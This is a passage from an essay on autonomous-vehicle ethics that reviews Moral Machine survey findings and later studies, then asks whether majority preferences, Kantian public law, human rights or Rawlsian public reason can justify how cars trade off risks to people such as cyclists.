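To check whether the makeup of their sample affected the results, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the country's population by gender, age, income and education. The effects kept their direction and order, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. Among the 492,921 questionnaire respondents they analysed, no split by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. For instance, men and women both favoured sparing women,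 but women did so more strongly. These checks reduce the concern about demographics, but they cannot show whether people who enjoy such a website think like people of the same age and income who don't.

Countries differed more than individuals did. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, grouped them by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
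- **Eastern:** many countries of Confucian or Islamic culture, such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for the young was much weaker here.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for the young, for women and for the fit were stronger here, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker.

Some preferences varied with national circumstances. In countries with more economic inequality, respondents favoured high-status characters more strongly. In poorer countries with weaker legal institutions, respondents were more forgiving of jaywalkers. People in individualistic cultures put more weight on the number of lives saved. The average preferences for sparing people who crossed legally and for sparing pedestrians over passengers were about the same in all three clusters.

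### What the researchers claimed for policy

The paper's policy advice is more modest than its reputation. Awad and colleagues say the three strongest preferences could serve as "building blocks" for machine ethics, or at least as topics for policymakers to consider. They write that policy need not be based mainly on public preferences, and that nobody should take their data as the final word on what a society wants. They do not ask Germany's ethics commission to drop its rule against distinctions by age, but they warn that officials who give children no special status will face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

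The researchers' main reason for listening to the public is that people won't buy or tolerate cars whose ethics they find repellent. This argument concerns social acceptance, and it would hold even if the public had no right to decide anything. In the closing pages, the researchers go further and look forward to a community deciding what is right and to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Critics who read the experiment as a plan for programming cars were exaggerating, but this passage gave them some basis for that reading.

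### Adding the option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose whom a self-driving car should spare. Someone who thought the car should ignore gender still had to pick the man or the woman, and could only try to base the choice on something else. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this forced choice had created some of the preferences that appeared in the results.

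Researchers surveyed 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the American and British populations, asking about one feature of the potential victims at a time. About half the respondents had to choose between two options, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The rest had a third option, to treat the lives of men and women equally. In the two-option version, 87.7% chose to save women, but 97.9% of those offered the third option chose it.

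Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that also made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but hardly anyone would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

The Moral Machine team replied in the same journal (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*) that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third. Fewer people would choose the third option if the same policy were described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated some of this. In a further survey of 843 Americans, they worded the third option as cars deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Support for equality fell but mostly survived. The table combines percentages from the article with those that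 Paulo and colleagues take from its supplement.

| Choice | Forced choice | Chose equality, first wording | Chose equality, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or the elderly | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More or fewer lives | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

With the second wording, 53.1% also wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

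The team's other reply used previously unpublished data. After their 13 decisions, visitors could adjust nine sliders, one for each preference, where the middle position meant treating the two sides equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for legal crossers stayed strong. For gender, fitness, swerving and pedestrians versus passengers, the most common position was the middle. The middle was also the most common choice for social status, even though visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas.

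The sliders are weaker evidence than they seem because each one started at the position implied by the visitor's own answers. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may not have wanted to contradict those answers. Someone who had kept saving children, for example, would have had to move the age slider back to the middle and in effect admit that their earlier choices were wrong. This makes the result for age less convincing and the result for status more so, since people did correct themselves on status.

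### The disputed figures

Paulo and Kirchmair's book relies on the last row of the table. Hölzer, citing page 6 of the supplement, thinks the book reversed the second survey's figures and that 17.9% is the share who would save more lives.

The rest of the published record makes his reading hard to accept. Bigman and Gray write that the second survey's results differed substantially from their main study's only on lawfulness. In the main study, 60.0% wanted to save more lives. If that share had dropped to 17.9% in the second survey, it would be very odd for them not to mention it.

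Awad and colleagues, the Moral Machine team, compared the same two tables and reported that the share choosing equality fell by between 16 and 27 percentage points on half of the questions. That also fits the book's figures, which show a fall of 21.8 points, from 39.7% to 17.9%. On Hölzer's reading, the share would have risen by about 42 points, and the team's reply mentions no such rise. The book's figures are therefore very probably right.

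But the book quotes the more favorable of two results. Its 81.6% for saving more lives comes from an online panel that wasn't designed to match the population. A sample that was designed to match it produced 60.0%, though the wording of the question made equality sound painless. Both results show a majority in favor of cars saving the larger group, but both are far below the 99.6% that the forced choice produced.

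### What "equally" might mean

A car could treat people equally either by tossing a coin to decide where to go or by ignoring who they are and staying in its lane. The difference matters most when the groups differ in size, because a coin toss would kill the larger group half the time, and almost nobody in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted to save fewer people.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, which in the sense they borrow from the philosopher Bernard Gert means that certain facts about the victims must not influence the decision. Impartiality only rules things out, so it needs a second rule to determine what the car should do. Suppose a woman is standing in the car's path and a man is standing beside that path. Staying on course gives them very unequal chances,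 but it is impartial because the woman dies because of where she is standing, regardless of her gender.

One study tested three impartial rules on 102 people recruited online: staying on course, choosing at random, and alternating from one accident to the next. Each person judged nine dilemmas in which the car could hit either a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. The options were to spare one person, spare the other, or follow the one impartial rule offered in that dilemma.

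| | Share choosing the impartial option |
|---|---|
| Rule: stay on course | 76% |
| Rule: choose at random | 67% |
| Rule: alternate | 61% |
| Dilemma: gender | 90% |
| Dilemma: social status | 74% |
| Dilemma: age | 41% |

Respondents preferred a car that simply stays on course when Paulo and colleagues offered them alternatives to random choice. Other researchers had concluded that people like random choice, but Paulo and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that it was the only impartial option in those earlier studies. Most people would presumably notice that staying on course has limits too. If a mother and child are both in the car's path and swerving either way would save one of them, staying on course kills both, so the rule needs an exception for deaths that the car can prevent.

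On age, nearly 59% of the 102 respondents wanted to save the child, compared with 38.8% and 22.2% under Bigman and Gray's two wordings. Part of the gap may be chance, because the sample was small. The options were also worded more bluntly. It is easier to endorse treating children and the elderly equally than to endorse a program that runs over a child because the child was in the way, although the two may be the same policy in practice.

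### Risk instead of certain death

In all these surveys, respondents know exactly who will die. A real car's choices involve small probabilities of harm, which it can shift by moving half a metre to one side. Google has patented a method for this, in which the car moves away from a lorry on one side even if that brings it closer to a small car on the other.

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany one picture each of a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the car left or right in 99 small steps, and bars on the screen showed how the probability of a collision changed. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. Driving exactly in the middle gave the lowest overall chance of a collision.

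When one neighbouring car carried more passengers, people moved away from it and closer to the emptier one instead of staying in the middle. An example with invented numbers shows why that can make sense. An empty self-driving car has five people in the car on its left and one in the car on its right. In the middle, it has a 2 in a million chance of hitting each car. Further right, it has a 1 in a million chance of hitting the fuller car and a 4 in a million chance of hitting the other. Moving right makes a crash more likely overall, but it reduces the expected number of people involved in one by a quarter.

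| Position | Collisions per million | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 2 + 2 = 4 | (2 × 5) + (2 × 1) = 12 |
| Further right | 1 + 4 = 5 | (1 × 5) + (4 × 1) = 9 |

Moving right causes more crashes but fewer deaths. Many of the respondents apparently would not stay in the middle, where collisions are fewest. The shift was small, though. In the fitted trend, the car moved by about 9 of the 99 steps when the passengers changed from one on each side to five against one.

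When respondents imagined sitting in the self-driving car themselves, they moved it almost as far, although this raised their own risk. Krügel and Uhl suspected a misunderstanding and invited some of them back, but 99 out of 108 knew that the middle was safest for the passenger. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma Bonnefon and colleagues described, in which people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers for others but don't want to own one, may be milder when the sacrifice is only a small risk. That is plausible, but Bonnefon's reluctant respondents were thinking about a car to buy, while Krügel and Uhl asked only where the car should drive.

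With one person in the car on the left and a cyclist on the right, respondents gave the cyclist slightly more room, though the difference could be chance. As the number of people in the car on the left rose, they chose positions closer to the cyclist. Because cars often carry several people and bicycles nearly always carry one, a rule that followed this preference would repeatedly take room from cyclists. Respondents who saw only one picture each had no chance to notice this. In the pictures, a crash with a bicycle also killed the people in the car, which hardly ever happens in reality. A survey with realistic injuries might well favour the cyclist more.

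In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch asked people to program a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the choice depended on how likely each side was to get hurt.

In ordinary traffic, people may also care about a driver's character, which these surveys leave out. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, showed ethicists and laypeople everyday driving scenes and varied the driver's character, whether the driver broke a rule and whether a collision followed. Character had the most consistent influence on their judgements. People are more willing to excuse a driver who speeds to get an injured passenger to hospital than one who speeds while drunk. A self-driving car has no character, and its nearest equivalent is its driving style. A cyclist may therefore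 mind a close pass partly because it looks inconsiderate, regardless of its effect on the injury rate.

### Does the law shape the answers?

*Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019), by the legal scholar Bert Huang, describes an experiment about a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger to save more people. Huang found evidence that what people hear about the law can sway their judgement of whether the car acted morally.

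A law can help produce the opinion that is supposed to justify it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base law on public opinion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 45% of a country thinks cars should sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians. Parliament requires it anyway, and a year later, partly because of the law, support has risen to 60%. Ministers announce that the public agrees with the law. If parliament had banned such sacrifices instead, the ban might have helped lower support to 30%, and ministers could have made the same announcement.

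In the Moral Machine data, respondents from countries with stronger legal institutions were harder on jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues presume that this reflects people's experience of how often others keep the rules and what happens to those who don't. If so, a lawmaker who asks the public about jaywalkers will get answers shaped partly by existing traffic law.

Basing a law on public opinion isn't entirely circular, because a law can sway opinion without determining it. A researcher could tell one group that the law requires a manoeuvre and another that the law forbids it. If most people in both groups gave the same answer, the law they had heard about could not be the reason. This would be a useful test of any preference a legislature planned to rely on.

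### One-off reactions and general policies

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques makes a more basic objection in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019). Users of the site decide what one car should do on one occasion, but anyone who programs a fleet is setting a policy. Hubert Etienne also objects to using reactions to single cases as a guide to how all cars should behave, and he extends the objection to a voting system that other researchers built from the Moral Machine data. According to *Applying AVWEWM to ethical decision-making during autonomous vehicle crashes*, he accepts that the results help us understand how people decide but denies that they entitle anyone to impose those preferences on cars.

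In a single picture, it may seem fair for the car to spare pedestrians who are crossing legally and hit the one who ignored the signal. But the picture doesn't show that, as a policy, this would make death a possible penalty for jaywalking and would most affect people who live along wide roads with few crossings.

The critics overstate their case when they complain of haste. The philosopher John Harris, quoted by Paulo and colleagues, describes the answers as given thoughtlessly, "as if playing a computer game". But Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* notes that visitors faced no time pressure. Those who opened the written descriptions of the victims also showed stronger preferences than those who only looked at the drawings. The way a question is put affects experts too. Paulo and colleagues cite work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no level of philosophical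 expertise that reduces the influence of order and wording on moral judgement.

The complaint about policy is stronger, and the later surveys allow a partial check on it because Bigman and Gray asked how cars should be programmed in general. If Jaques and Etienne are right, preferences that are only reactions to a picture should fade when the question is about policy. The preferences for women, fit people and people of high status faded almost to nothing, but the preference for saving more lives did not fade. The check is only partial because Bigman and Gray changed several things at once, including adding the third option. Their respondents were also told nothing about a policy's long-term effects, such as who would gain from it or how pedestrians might change their behaviour.

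### Which preferences hold up

The preference for saving the larger group persists across nearly every change of method. It appears in the Moral Machine, on the sliders, in both of Bigman and Gray's wordings and in the small risks that Krügel and Uhl studied. Cecchini and colleagues report that people in driving simulators also show it, along with preferences for humans over animals and for the young, although a pavement or crossing can make them less willing to sacrifice someone. The strength of the preference varies, and in traffic it amounts to a small steering adjustment. The preference for humans over pets also seems consistent, but Bigman and Gray did not test it.

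Opinion on age is far less settled. The share of people who would save the young over the old ranges from 22% to 96%, depending on the question. Hardly anybody wants to favour the old, so people mainly disagree about whether a car should consider age at all, and a legislator could find a survey to support either answer. Opinion on jaywalkers also changes with the wording, with a bare majority against them in one version and a majority in favour of treating them equally in the other.

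People consider gender, fitness and social status mainly when a survey forces them to choose. Staying on course had the smallest effect on people's choices in the Moral Machine, but it was the most popular impartial choice in the 2025 study. This suggests that people use it as a tie-breaker when they don't want to compare the victims.

The surveys show no strong preference between protecting passengers and protecting pedestrians, and many people would apparently protect both equally. None of these surveys covered the trade-off between a cyclist's safety and a passenger's time, which a car has to make whenever it comes up behind a bicycle.

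## Whether a majority may decide: error, equal rights and public reason

Suppose the missing survey were run with a representative sample and clear questions, and 70% of respondents wanted the car to pass the cyclist closely rather than wait. A manufacturer cites the result and programs its fleet to match. The cyclist could object that the 70% are wrong, because saving half a minute isn't worth the danger. She could also object that even if they are right, answering a survey gives them no authority over her. People often treat these objections as one, but they need separate answers, because even a perfect argument for the close pass would answer only the first.

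### From "most people prefer it" to "it is right"

The complaint about error is aimed at a very short inference:

1. Most people prefer that cars do X.
2. So it is right for cars to do X.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object that this derives an "ought" from an "is". The first line describes opinions and the second is a claim about what ought to happen, but purely descriptive premises cannot validly support such a claim. The paper compares this to arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The inference would be just as invalid if its conclusion happened to be true.

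The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences we observe in people. Kim and colleagues think this premise is plainly false. Most people cheat a little, according to research they cite, and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. Designers could keep bad preferences out of the data, but they would then be using their own ethical principles to decide which preferences are bad, and they should state and defend those principles to everyone.

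The Moral Machine illustrates the difficulty because its dilemmas left out race, an omission that Kim and colleagues call an ethical choice in itself. Anyone who programmed cars from the data would be relying on an inaccurate record of the culture, since it omits widespread racial bias, and on an unsound ethics, since nobody had screened the other preferences. This criticism is fair to such a programmer but less fair to the researchers. One of them, Jean-François Bonnefon, later explained in a remark quoted by Paulo and colleagues that the experiment included social status and fitness partly to make clear that nobody should follow the results blindly.

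Social status is a good test of the inference. Prospect magazine noted that homeless people counted for less than executives in the Moral Machine's results. If 80% of people in a country sincerely and calmly held that view, the two-line argument would make it right for a car there to steer away from an executive and into a homeless man. Almost nobody would accept this, including people who would use the same argument to show that cars should save the larger group. The argument also implies that the manoeuvre would become wrong if support fell from 51% to 49%, even if nothing about either person had changed. It further implies that everyone who campaigned against a popular injustice was mistaken until a majority agreed with them.

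Some philosophers come close to accepting this. Relativists hold that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the beliefs, traditions or practices of a group. Paulo and colleagues cite Thomas Pölzler, who argues that relativism may be more convincing than its rival. But even a relativist needn't endorse every survey result. A group's traditions may include a constitution that declares everyone equal, and a preference for executives would then conflict with the group's own standards.

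A utilitarian might instead treat preferences as a measure of welfare, so that a car which satisfies the most preferences does the most good. Kim and colleagues reply that classical utilitarians understood utility as something valuable in itself, such as happiness, while a preference may express only prejudice. A stranger's choice of the executive is no evidence of how much happiness either man's life contains.

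When many people independently reach the same view, their agreement is still some evidence for it, unless they share a source of error, as they often do on moral questions. People lack facts or overlook them, anger and disgust narrow their attention, and they favour themselves and those like them. Most drivers answering the overtaking survey would never have seen injury figures, and they would be the ones kept waiting, so their agreement would be poor evidence.

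Agreement about saving more lives is better evidence, because nobody can know in advance which group they will be in. Support for it is also stronger than Hölzer believed. Paulo and colleagues report that Yochanan Bigman confirmed that two numbers in his supplementary table were reversed, so the 81.6% that Hölzer disputed is correct.

### Harris's attack on the Moral Machine

Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, reconstructs the researchers' reasoning in four steps:

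1. Find out what "public morality" would prefer.
2. Use the finding to claim that the public accepts these preferences, and persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars contain the best solutions.
3. Presume that the citizens' agreement gives moral licence to act on the preferences.
4. Conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare or condemn people outside them when those people's deaths will preserve the car and its occupants.

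He thinks the project fails at every step. He says public morality grew slowly out of history, art, literature and personal experience, and that yes-or-no answers on a website don't capture it. He compares deriving moral licence from agreement to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be.

The comparison works for the homeless man, whose claim to life doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of him, but not for every traffic rule. There is no correct side of the road to drive on until people settle on one, and then their choice is a good reason to comply. Software for self-driving vehicles includes a few choices of that sort, such as which of two cars goes first when both reach a narrow gap together. The cyclist's clearance falls between these two kinds of case. Opinion can't change how many people a close pass injures, but how much delay a town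 should accept to prevent an injury may depend partly on what its people care about.

Harris's fourth step is the least fair. Visitors to the Moral Machine slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, so a general permission to sacrifice people outside the car does not follow from their answers.

He also makes a legal argument from two English cases. In 1884 a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy, who was in a coma, to keep themselves and a third man alive. In 2000 the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation would kill the weaker one. The judges had evidence from several teams of doctors and said their ruling applied only to that case. Harris concludes that a mature democracy permits the killing of an innocent person only after a long and careful process, if at all. He thinks it extraordinarily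 naive to settle such deaths beforehand in a program.

Paulo and colleagues answer that legislatures often change the law and may consult public preferences when they do. A conflict with current law alone can't show that a preference is immoral, because perhaps the law should change. They add that the sailors made one decision in an emergency, whereas a legislature regulating cars makes a general rule for accidents that will very likely happen.

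These replies refute Harris's claim that the surveys are useless. They don't refute his best point, because Paulo and colleagues also think that a preference must be approved by a legislature and be constitutional before it binds anyone. That requirement would apply even if the majority were right.

### Ethicists disagree too

The public can be wrong, but consulting experts instead doesn't close the gap between "is" and "ought". Kim and colleagues examine a system built by Anderson and Anderson, which learned ethical principles from professional ethicists' judgements about particular cases. "Most ethicists think X" describes opinion, just as "most people think X" does. Ethicists' intuitions may be more likely to match the correct principles, but nobody can check that without already knowing the principles, and anyone who knew them wouldn't need the intuitions. Kim and colleagues add that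 experts notoriously disagree, and that their intuitions don't differ much from other people's.

Sometimes an ethicist even changes her own mind. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem, argued in 1985 that a bystander may divert the trolley, but in 2008, as Hölzer recounts, she gave up that judgement. A regulator who asked her in both years whether a car may be steered into one person to save five could have received opposite advice from the same careful philosopher.

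All this puts ethicists and the public roughly level on intuitions, but it doesn't show that the public is right. Ethicists do have an advantage in argument. They are practised at spotting inconsistencies and at following a principle to consequences its supporters hadn't noticed, and other people can check that work without trusting anyone's intuitions.

Majorities can be wrong, so a rule's popularity doesn't show that it is right. But this doesn't show who should decide instead. Courts make mistakes too, and people still have reason to obey them. Whether a fallible majority could have that kind of authority is a question about legitimacy.

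### The Kantian argument for public law

Immanuel Kant gave an answer in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), and some philosophers of machine ethics now apply it to self-driving vehicles. It runs like this:

1. People are moral equals, so nobody has a natural right to rule anybody else.
2. People's rights come into conflict, and reason alone can't fix exactly where one person's right ends and another's begins. Reasonable people will therefore disagree.
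3. Anyone who enforces their own view of the matter, however sincerely, subjects the others to a private will.
4. Only a public authority that acts for everyone, under laws to which everyone could consent, can settle the dispute and still treat people as equals.
5. So people have a duty to live under such an authority and to accept its decisions, even those they believe are mistaken.

The cyclist has a right to bodily safety, and the passenger has a right to use the road. We can establish by reason that neither right is unlimited: the passenger may not run her over, and she may not demand an empty road. But we can't establish by reason alone that the car must leave her 1.5 metres of clearance rather than 1.2. If the manufacturer picks 1.2 because its engineers sincerely think that is fair, she is still subject to the manufacturer's decision, even if 1.2 is the right number. Kant thought this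 problem would arise even if everyone behaved perfectly.

Thomas Hobbes and John Locke also argued that people need a state to settle their disputes, but their reason was that life without one would go badly. Someone who cares more about doing right than about results could accept that and still defy any law she thought wrong. Kant's argument gives even her a reason to obey, because overriding the law with her own judgement is itself a failure to treat others as equals.

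The Kantian objection is to a majority that acts outside the rule of law, so it applies to polls but not to democratic lawmaking under a constitution. Suppose 60% of respondents in a poll favour 1.2 metres and a manufacturer adopts it, while in the country next door parliament passes a law requiring 1.2 metres, also with 60% of the votes. The respondents are private individuals stating their preferences, and the manufacturer chose both the question and whether to follow the answer. The cyclist cannot appeal against them or vote them out. A parliament holds an office in which it acts for her as well, under a constitution that protects her from it, and she can challenge its law in court or campaign for its repeal. Among real institutions, democratic lawmaking under a constitution comes closest to everyone deciding together.

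Actual parliaments fall short of this picture because they listen to manufacturers more than to cyclists. The cyclist also never agreed to join the state, just as Hume's sleeping passenger never agreed to board the ship. A Kantian can reply that actual consent isn't needed, because the test of a law is whether everyone *could* consent to it. The argument then no longer depends on a fictional history, but the Kantian must still explain what everyone could consent to. Kant's own examples of what fails the test are extreme. He rules out a law with no rational basis at all and a constitution that establishes a caste system.

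The duty to obey unjust laws therefore has a limit. A law that clearly violates people's equality doesn't bind, so a statute that told cars to spare executives before the homeless would have no authority. A statute that set the clearance somewhat too low would still bind the cyclist while she fought it. But people can disagree about whether a law clearly violates equality. Some think a rule that favours children insults the equal standing of the old, while others think it gives each person the same chance of a full life. On Kant's own reasoning, neither side may impose its view, so a legislature or court has to settle this too.

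Applying the argument to the trolley problem, Kantians say that a person who privately believes in pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley must defer to the law, which already forbids it. They think the law is unsettled for the driver of a runaway trolley, because it forbids killing the one person on the side track but also requires reasonable care towards the five ahead, and hasn't established which duty takes priority. In that case, they argue, a self-driving car may follow an ethical principle such as minimising harm, as long as somebody could defend the choice with a reasonable legal argument.

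Existing law seldom specifies how to weigh a cyclist's risk against a passenger's, so the Kantian argument leaves engineers with their own principles for most of what driving software does until a legislature acts. But the argument already implies that a company does wrong if it lets its cars ignore a passing-distance law because the police rarely enforce it, since the law's authority doesn't come from the fines.

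### Human rights as a limit on the vote

Human rights law makes Kant's abstract test of equality more specific. Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler (2020), in *Programming Away Human Rights and Responsibilities?*, argue that turning the Moral Machine's findings into principles for cars would violate human rights law and human dignity. Such an argument could rest on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to life and grants its rights without distinction of sex, property, social origin or "other status". A program that spared women before men, or executives before the homeless, would make distinctions the Declaration forbids. Majority support wouldn't justify such a program, because rights are meant to protect people from those who outnumber them. Germany has already banned cars from weighing personal features.

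The argument of Kochupillai and colleagues is strongest on discrimination and harder to apply when everyone involved has the same right. Everyone in a dilemma case has a right to life, so a ban on discrimination settles what the car must ignore but not where it should go. Paulo and colleagues think human rights may require more. They point out that the European Court of Human Rights requires states to protect people from avoidable dangers. Suppose a car could save either of two people by hitting the other, and will kill both if nobody has programmed it to choose. They write that, on the prevailing view in German criminal law, choosing is excusable only if the person who decides is saving their own life, so both people die and the law remains "blameless". They consider that a heavy loss in something as routine as road traffic, and suggest that the state's duty to protect life might oblige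 it to have the car save one of them.

Ordinary driving raises a different problem, which is how much risk a right to life allows. The right can't forbid all risk without forbidding cars, but its text contains no numerical limit, so someone has to set one.

Paulo and colleagues also suggest how to recognise the votes that need the most scrutiny. If 70% of a population is elderly and the vote is about whether cars should save the old or the young, the majority is voting against a group that everyone can identify. The same thing happened when 55 of the town's 100 residents chose the close pass, because people who would save half a minute outvoted people who might end up in hospital. A vote to save the larger group is less worrying because it doesn't set one identifiable group against another.

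Rights are less of an escape from politics than their defenders sometimes imply, because judges interpret them, disagree about them, and settle their disagreements by majority vote. But judges, unlike voters, must publish reasons for their decisions, and they can't give the majority's preference as a reason.

### Reasons that people of different outlooks can accept

In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) propose roughly that everyone who makes the rules should follow public reason, an idea they take from the American philosopher John Rawls. Public reason is the requirement that binding rules be justified by reasons that people of differing moral outlooks can accept. Rawls thought that people in a free society will always hold different religions and philosophies that are reasonable yet incompatible, which he called reasonable pluralism. A rule that affects fundamental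 rights shouldn't rest on any one of these outlooks. Neither "Utilitarianism is true" nor a verse of scripture would therefore be an acceptable justification. "Fewer people will get hurt" would be, because a utilitarian, a Kantian and a Christian can each accept it on their own grounds. Rawls called the stock of such shared commitments an overlapping consensus.

Brändle and Schmidt offer this as a middle way between the views of two philosophers. Himmelreich called for a political compromise rather than a moral solution. Geoff Keeling replied that a society might agree on something immoral. Brändle and Schmidt think Keeling is right to want a moral standard, but that if he takes it from one moral theory, people who reject that theory have no reason to accept the result. Shared commitments would supply a moral standard that doesn't depend on any one theory.

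Their method has four stages. First, researchers identify the relevant commitments that all reasonable outlooks share, which is partly a job for sociologists. Then they look for conflicts among them. For example, people have a right to mobility, but nobody has a right to impose a serious health risk on someone else. Next, they resolve the conflicts by adjusting the commitments, any of which can be revised. Finally, they choose the most plausible set overall, and a rule for cars is justified if it belongs to that set. Rawls calls the outcome full reflective equilibrium. Opinion surveys can help at the first stage, but Brändle and Schmidt say that the Moral Machine offers limited data on what people share, and they warn against treating what most participants chose as sufficient justification.

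They prefer this approach for two reasons. The first is stability. If cyclists put up with a passing rule only because they are outnumbered, they will overturn it as soon as their numbers grow, and engineers will have to start again. The second is political autonomy, which Neufeld (2022) defines in terms of laws that the citizens living under them authorise together and whose reasons those citizens can accept. A cyclist would then follow a rule that she could have made herself.

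Andersson, in *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason*, argues that in realistic circumstances the appeal to political autonomy often becomes a reason to oppose public reason. Suppose nine in ten citizens share a religious reason for a law and find the secular reasons for it unconvincing. If autonomy means living under laws whose reasons you accept, openly basing the law on the religious reason might give more people autonomy. Andersson thinks a better account of autonomy can avoid this problem. The objection still matters because, without autonomy, Brändle and Schmidt would have to rely on stability, and a rule can be stable simply because people put up with it, which doesn't make it legitimate.

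### Does public reason settle how to overtake a cyclist?

Brändle and Schmidt discuss a case much like the overtaking example, in which a car changes its path to lower the risk of hitting a cyclist and so raises its own risk of hitting an object. They find two reasons for doing this that people of many outlooks could accept. The cyclist is more vulnerable and would probably suffer worse injuries. And the car's user brings the speed and mass that make a crash so dangerous, so it seems unfair to put most of the added risk on the cyclist. Among the reasons against it, they mention the need for an efficient transport system.

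In the overtaking example, passing close causes 6 serious injuries per million encounters, passing wide causes 7 and staying behind causes 2. If the car has to pass, "fewer injuries in total" favours passing close, and "whoever brings the danger should bear it" favours passing wide. Both are public reasons, and people can reasonably give more weight to either, so public reason doesn't settle which way the car should pass.

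Public reason gives more guidance on whether to pass at all. If waiting delays one passenger by half a minute, a million encounters add up to about 8,300 hours of delay. Waiting prevents 4 serious injuries compared with the close pass, so preventing each injury takes roughly 2,100 hours, or 87 days, of delay. Even if each hour is valued at $20, that is about $42,000 per injury, far less than transport agencies usually reckon a serious injury to cost. It is hard to think of a moral outlook that would justify telling the cyclist this is too much to ask. On these figures, public reason excludes the close pass, and also the wide pass, since that causes even more injuries.

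On the ten-mile road with nowhere to pull over, a cyclist riding at 12 miles an hour takes 50 minutes, and a car at 50 miles an hour takes 12. If ten people in ten cars queue behind her for the whole distance, each loses 38 minutes. If the injury figures stay the same, preventing one serious injury requires about 180 years of combined waiting.

| | Short road | Ten-mile road |
|---|---|---|
| People delayed per encounter | 1 | 10 |
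| Delay for each person | 30 seconds | 38 minutes |
| Waiting per serious injury prevented, compared with the close pass | 87 days | about 180 years |

Someone who adds up all the waiting will want the car to pass, while someone who compares what each individual stands to lose will weigh 38 minutes against a serious injury and may still want it to wait. Each relies on a reason the other could recognise. Public reason still excludes some rules, such as passing closer than the width of the road requires, or giving cyclists less room on the grounds that they are a nuisance. But it permits several others, and someone has to choose among them.

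Brändle and Schmidt expect this. They think a society that shares many commitments could justify precise rules for how much risk a car may impose. For a society that shares few, they suggest holding self-driving vehicles to roughly the same rules as human drivers, as a stopgap, and letting legislatures enact those rules by majority vote. Many American states, for example, already require drivers to leave cyclists at least three feet of space. They admit that the stopgap is unsatisfying, because traffic law for humans relies on notions such as "anticipatory driving" that are difficult to turn into code, and because the stopgap would miss the chance to give cars better rules than a human could follow.

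They also consider a veto, under which a society might refuse to license self-driving cars at all if people can't agree on what counts as a responsible driver or which values the cars should follow. Brändle and Schmidt imagine a Kantian who can't in good conscience ride in a car programmed on utilitarian lines, and who gradually loses access to transport as such cars replace the alternatives. The example supports a shared rule more than a ban. A ban would leave the cyclist among human drivers, who have hurt cyclists far more often than Waymo's cars have, and she could fairly ask for a public reason for that too.

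### What is left to vote on

Rights and public reason together remove some questions from the vote entirely and narrow others.

| Question | What a majority may decide |
|---|---|
| Should a car consider gender, wealth or fitness when it chooses whom to hit? | Nothing, because any answer but "no" denies some people equal standing |
| Should it consider age? | Disputed. Where the constitution doesn't settle the matter, a legislature may, subject to the courts |
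| Should it steer towards one person to save several? | Possibly, but some legal systems may forbid it whatever the majority wants |
| How much danger may a car impose on one road user? | The level, below a ceiling that protects everyone |
| Should it wait behind a cyclist? | On the ten-mile road, yes or no. On the short road, the reasons all favour waiting |
| Which car goes first through a narrow gap? | Anything that treats road users alike |

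The ceiling in the fourth row is the least certain of these limits. Courts can tell that a car that ran cyclists off the road would violate their rights, but no declaration of rights establishes whether 3 serious injuries per million encounters is tolerable and 5 is not. If a legislature sets the ceiling by majority vote, the people whom the ceiling should protect from the majority depend on that majority for protection. Requiring the legislature to publish its reasons and letting courts review them reduces this problem but does not remove it.

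The 55 residents who favour the close pass therefore have no right to impose it in the town to save half a minute. They might have that right on the ten-mile road if they act through a council or parliament with the power to make traffic law and the cyclists can contest the result. A cyclist from the next town who rides that road every morning but has no vote there may question whether this process includes her.

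## Who counts as a stakeholder

The town can't settle this cyclist's case by a vote, because it would first have to decide whether she may take part. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. People can't choose the first electorate democratically, because any democratic decision already requires an electorate. A stakeholder is a person with a claim to be heard on a rule because it affects or binds them. But a rule can affect people it doesn't bind, and knowing whether it affects or binds someone doesn't settle how much influence they should have.

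### Everyone the rule affects

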